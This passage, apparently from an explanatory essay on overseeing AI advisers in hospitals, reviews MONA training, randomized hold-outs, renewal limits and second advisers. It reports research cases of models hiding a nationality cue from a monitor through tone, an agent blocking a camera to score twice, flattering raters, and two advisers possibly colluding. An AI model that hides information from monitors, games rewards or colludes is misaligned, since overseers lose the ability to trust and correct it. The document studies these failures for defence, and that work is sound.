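These schemes all pay only once an outcome or some other evidence is available. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training a system on an overseer's judgment, made before anyone sees the result. For the hospital, a panel of senior doctors could rate how useful each recommendation is likely to be. Training would reward the system only for that rating, not for anything that happened later, including whether doctors followed the advice. The system would then have no reason to accept a lower rating today to gain more influence next month.

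The researchers proved this with the same kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used, and tested it in three settings. In one, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. Training on each step separately, with the same feedback, prevented this hinting.

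The model used the trick again when the researchers rated each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. Similarly, in a hospital where the adviser writes summaries for doctors, the adviser could learn to slant them again if the panel's ratings depended on how a simulated doctor responded.

In another setting, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that in 91.5% of cases, ordinary training led the agent to block the camera and score twice. With perfect advance approval, it never did so and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time.

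Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval that a model had learned. In the best of those runs the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might do better.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not stop an adviser from flattering the panel now. The language models that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval learned mostly this kind of behaviour. Advance approval can also reduce performance, because the system may never learn a good strategy that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

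### Holding out a random share of cases

A hospital can test the advice itself by holding out some cases for doctors to decide without it. If it holds out 5% of 10,000 cases a year, doctors decide 500 on their own, and each of those counts twenty times when the hospital estimates what would have happened to everyone without the advice. The adviser can then no longer benefit from the hospital not knowing how its patients would have done without the advice.

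Suppose 24% of patients return to hospital when doctors decide alone and 20% when they have the advice. The table shows how many extra returns to hospital hold-outs of different sizes would cause, and how likely each is to detect the benefit within a year at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share held out | Patients | Additional returns to hospital | Chance of showing the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
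| 1% | 100 | 4 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 20 | 54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 81% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 80 | 97% |

The ethical problem is that those additional returns fall on patients who did not choose to go without the advice, while most of the benefit goes to later patients. But nobody knows before the test whether the advice helps, and if it does harm, the held-out patients escape it.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that using a hold-out can be more ethical than avoiding one. A hold-out confines the harm to a small group, whereas retraining a score on patients it has already helped makes it less accurate for everyone. Under assumptions about how quickly risks change and how much accuracy matters, they prove that the total harm from never updating, or from retraining on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population,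 while the total harm with a well-chosen hold-out grows more slowly.

The paper also estimates the best hold-out size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271 pregnancies, or about 2.6%. The paper's figures imply between 15 and 35 additional cases among the women held out, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population. The best share shrinks as the population grows, and a hold-out that is somewhat too large does less harm than one that is too small.

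Doctors may learn what the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to held-out patients. Assigning different doctors to the two groups would prevent this. Where every decision must be made with advice, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that the institution will have to use a less accurate score.

### Limits on time, share and content

An expiry date makes an institution decide again, but it also gives the adviser a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Maskin and Tirole showed with their model that renewal works best when the hospital can tell by the review date whether the advice was right, so that date should depend on when enough evidence will be available. With a 5% hold-out, an annual review in the example above would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real benefit. After two years, the chance would be about 83%.

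The evidence should also come from someone other than the adviser. A vendor that reports its own adherence rate and accuracy can choose measures that favour renewal. If an independent analyst compares the held-out patients with the rest, the vendor has less influence over the result. No experiment has tested such a renewal rule for AI advice, so the support for it comes from economic models and the arithmetic of hold-outs.

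Capping the share of decisions an adviser can settle limits the damage it can do, as Oberman proved for an individual user. But the adviser still has an incentive to build influence up to the cap, and the cap limits good advice as much as bad. The adviser must also be unable to influence the cap itself, yet the managers who enforce it may use the same system every day.

Erasing the adviser's memory between sessions is harder to apply in a hospital. In Oberman's model, a reset also returns the person's reliance to its starting point, but doctors would still remember last week's advice. The hospital would need to interrupt their habits too, for instance by rotating them through the held-out cases. Rotation would also let them practise deciding alone, which neither a cap nor a reset does.

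The hospital can also limit what the adviser can say. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts it to a short list of safe answers. An adviser that can only mark a name "yes" or "no" can't flatter a doctor or write a slanted summary. The reward for each answer must be settled before the next question, because answers that are harmless separately could be harmful in combination. But doctors would lose the explanations that might help them notice a mistake.

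### Making refusal easy

To protect people's ability to override AI advice, declining it should first take no more effort than accepting it. If declining requires a written reason, accepting should too, and neither choice should affect a bonus or performance review. This removes the pressure that RealPage's clients and naviHealth's case managers described. Requiring reasons for both choices takes time on every case, but if a hospital requires none, it loses the record of why doctors disagreed. The support for this approach is mostly inference from the RealPage and naviHealth examples.

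Asking for a judgment before showing the advice has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people a task about nutrition. When people had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it, they accepted wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. But they rated the designs that reduced over-reliance most the lowest. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. A tired doctor with 60 patients to review might also enter a careless first answer.

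Recording that answer also shows how often the advice changes a doctor's decisions, which her adherence rate can't. The record doesn't show whose decision was better when she and the system disagreed, because the hospital still sees only one outcome per patient.

A doctor can use a second adviser to find cases that need her attention, by checking where the two disagree. Suppose two systems each give the wrong yes-or-no answer for 10% of patients. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18% of patients and are both wrong on 1%. If they learned from the same records and are both wrong on 8%, they disagree on 4%, and a doctor who checks only the disagreements will miss most of the errors. Hudson's proofs and small experiments support scoring such advisers against each other, but two systems with a shared interest could still coordinate on misleading advice.

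### Where the designs conflict

Letting people override advice freely restores the adviser's incentive to persuade, because in Oberman's model the adviser gains more from building reliance when people follow less of its advice. A hospital that removes a binding commitment but still pays per accepted recommendation could therefore get more slanted advice, so it should change the payment first. Changing the payment doesn't help if the vendor profits from the decision itself, for example by supplying the nurses. In that case, a binding rule with a cap may produce better decisions than advice the hospital is free to override, as in Dessein's comparison.

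Compensating an adviser for losing its contract conflicts with using renewal to discipline it. The compensation removes the adviser's incentive to please the hospital's managers, but also its incentive to earn renewal by giving good advice. A hospital could compensate the system in training and still let the vendor lose the contract at review. But if the vendor then keeps whichever version wins renewals, this selection can restore the behaviour that training removed. The same can happen with a system trained on advance approval.

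Hold-outs conflict with doctors' freedom. A doctor who thinks a held-out patient is in danger should be able to ask for the score. Each request makes the comparison less reliable, because the patients who leave the hold-out are likely to be the sickest. Counting those patients in their original group keeps the comparison fair, though it makes the effect of the advice look smaller.

### The hospital's choice

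Since 2006, Scotland's health service has used a score for people's risk of emergency admission, which family doctors can consult when deciding whom to help early. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built a fourth version from the records of 4.8 million people. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more went on to need emergency admission than among the previous version's top 50,000. The researchers stress that the score does not replace clinical judgment.

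The new version learned from patients whom doctors may have helped because of the old score, so it could underestimate their risk. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This protects such patients without a hold-out and reduces accuracy only slightly, but it cannot correct an old score that was too high.

A hospital starting a care programme could pay the vendor a flat fee and, from the beginning, randomly divide patients into three groups. For 10% of patients, doctors would fill the programme's places without seeing the vendor's score. For another 45%, doctors would record their own judgment before seeing the score, then decide freely. For the remaining 45%, the hospital would follow the score unless a doctor or patient had facts that the records lacked. Each group would get its share of the places, so the trial would change how the hospital chose patients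 but not how many it enrolled.

Comparing the groups would show whether the score helps and whether the doctors' overrides improve on it. The car-parts retailer used its trial to answer the second question, but few hospitals that use such scores could answer either. An analyst independent of the vendor would report the results before the hospital decided whether to continue.

A narrow binding rule would be better if overrides made results worse and the hospital could not tell in advance which ones would help. It would also suit urgent decisions where a review would use up the time for treatment, if a wrong decision does little harm or is easy to reverse. In either case, the score must predict what the hospital cares about. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used spending as a measure of need, so a binding rule would have held doctors to that measure.

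The rule could cover only some of the programme's places. The hospital could automatically enrol patients with full records and very high scores, and let doctors fill the remaining places with new patients or those the score missed. It would still have to leave a few randomly chosen high-scoring patients to the doctors' judgment, or it would lose the evidence it needs to decide whether to keep the rule.
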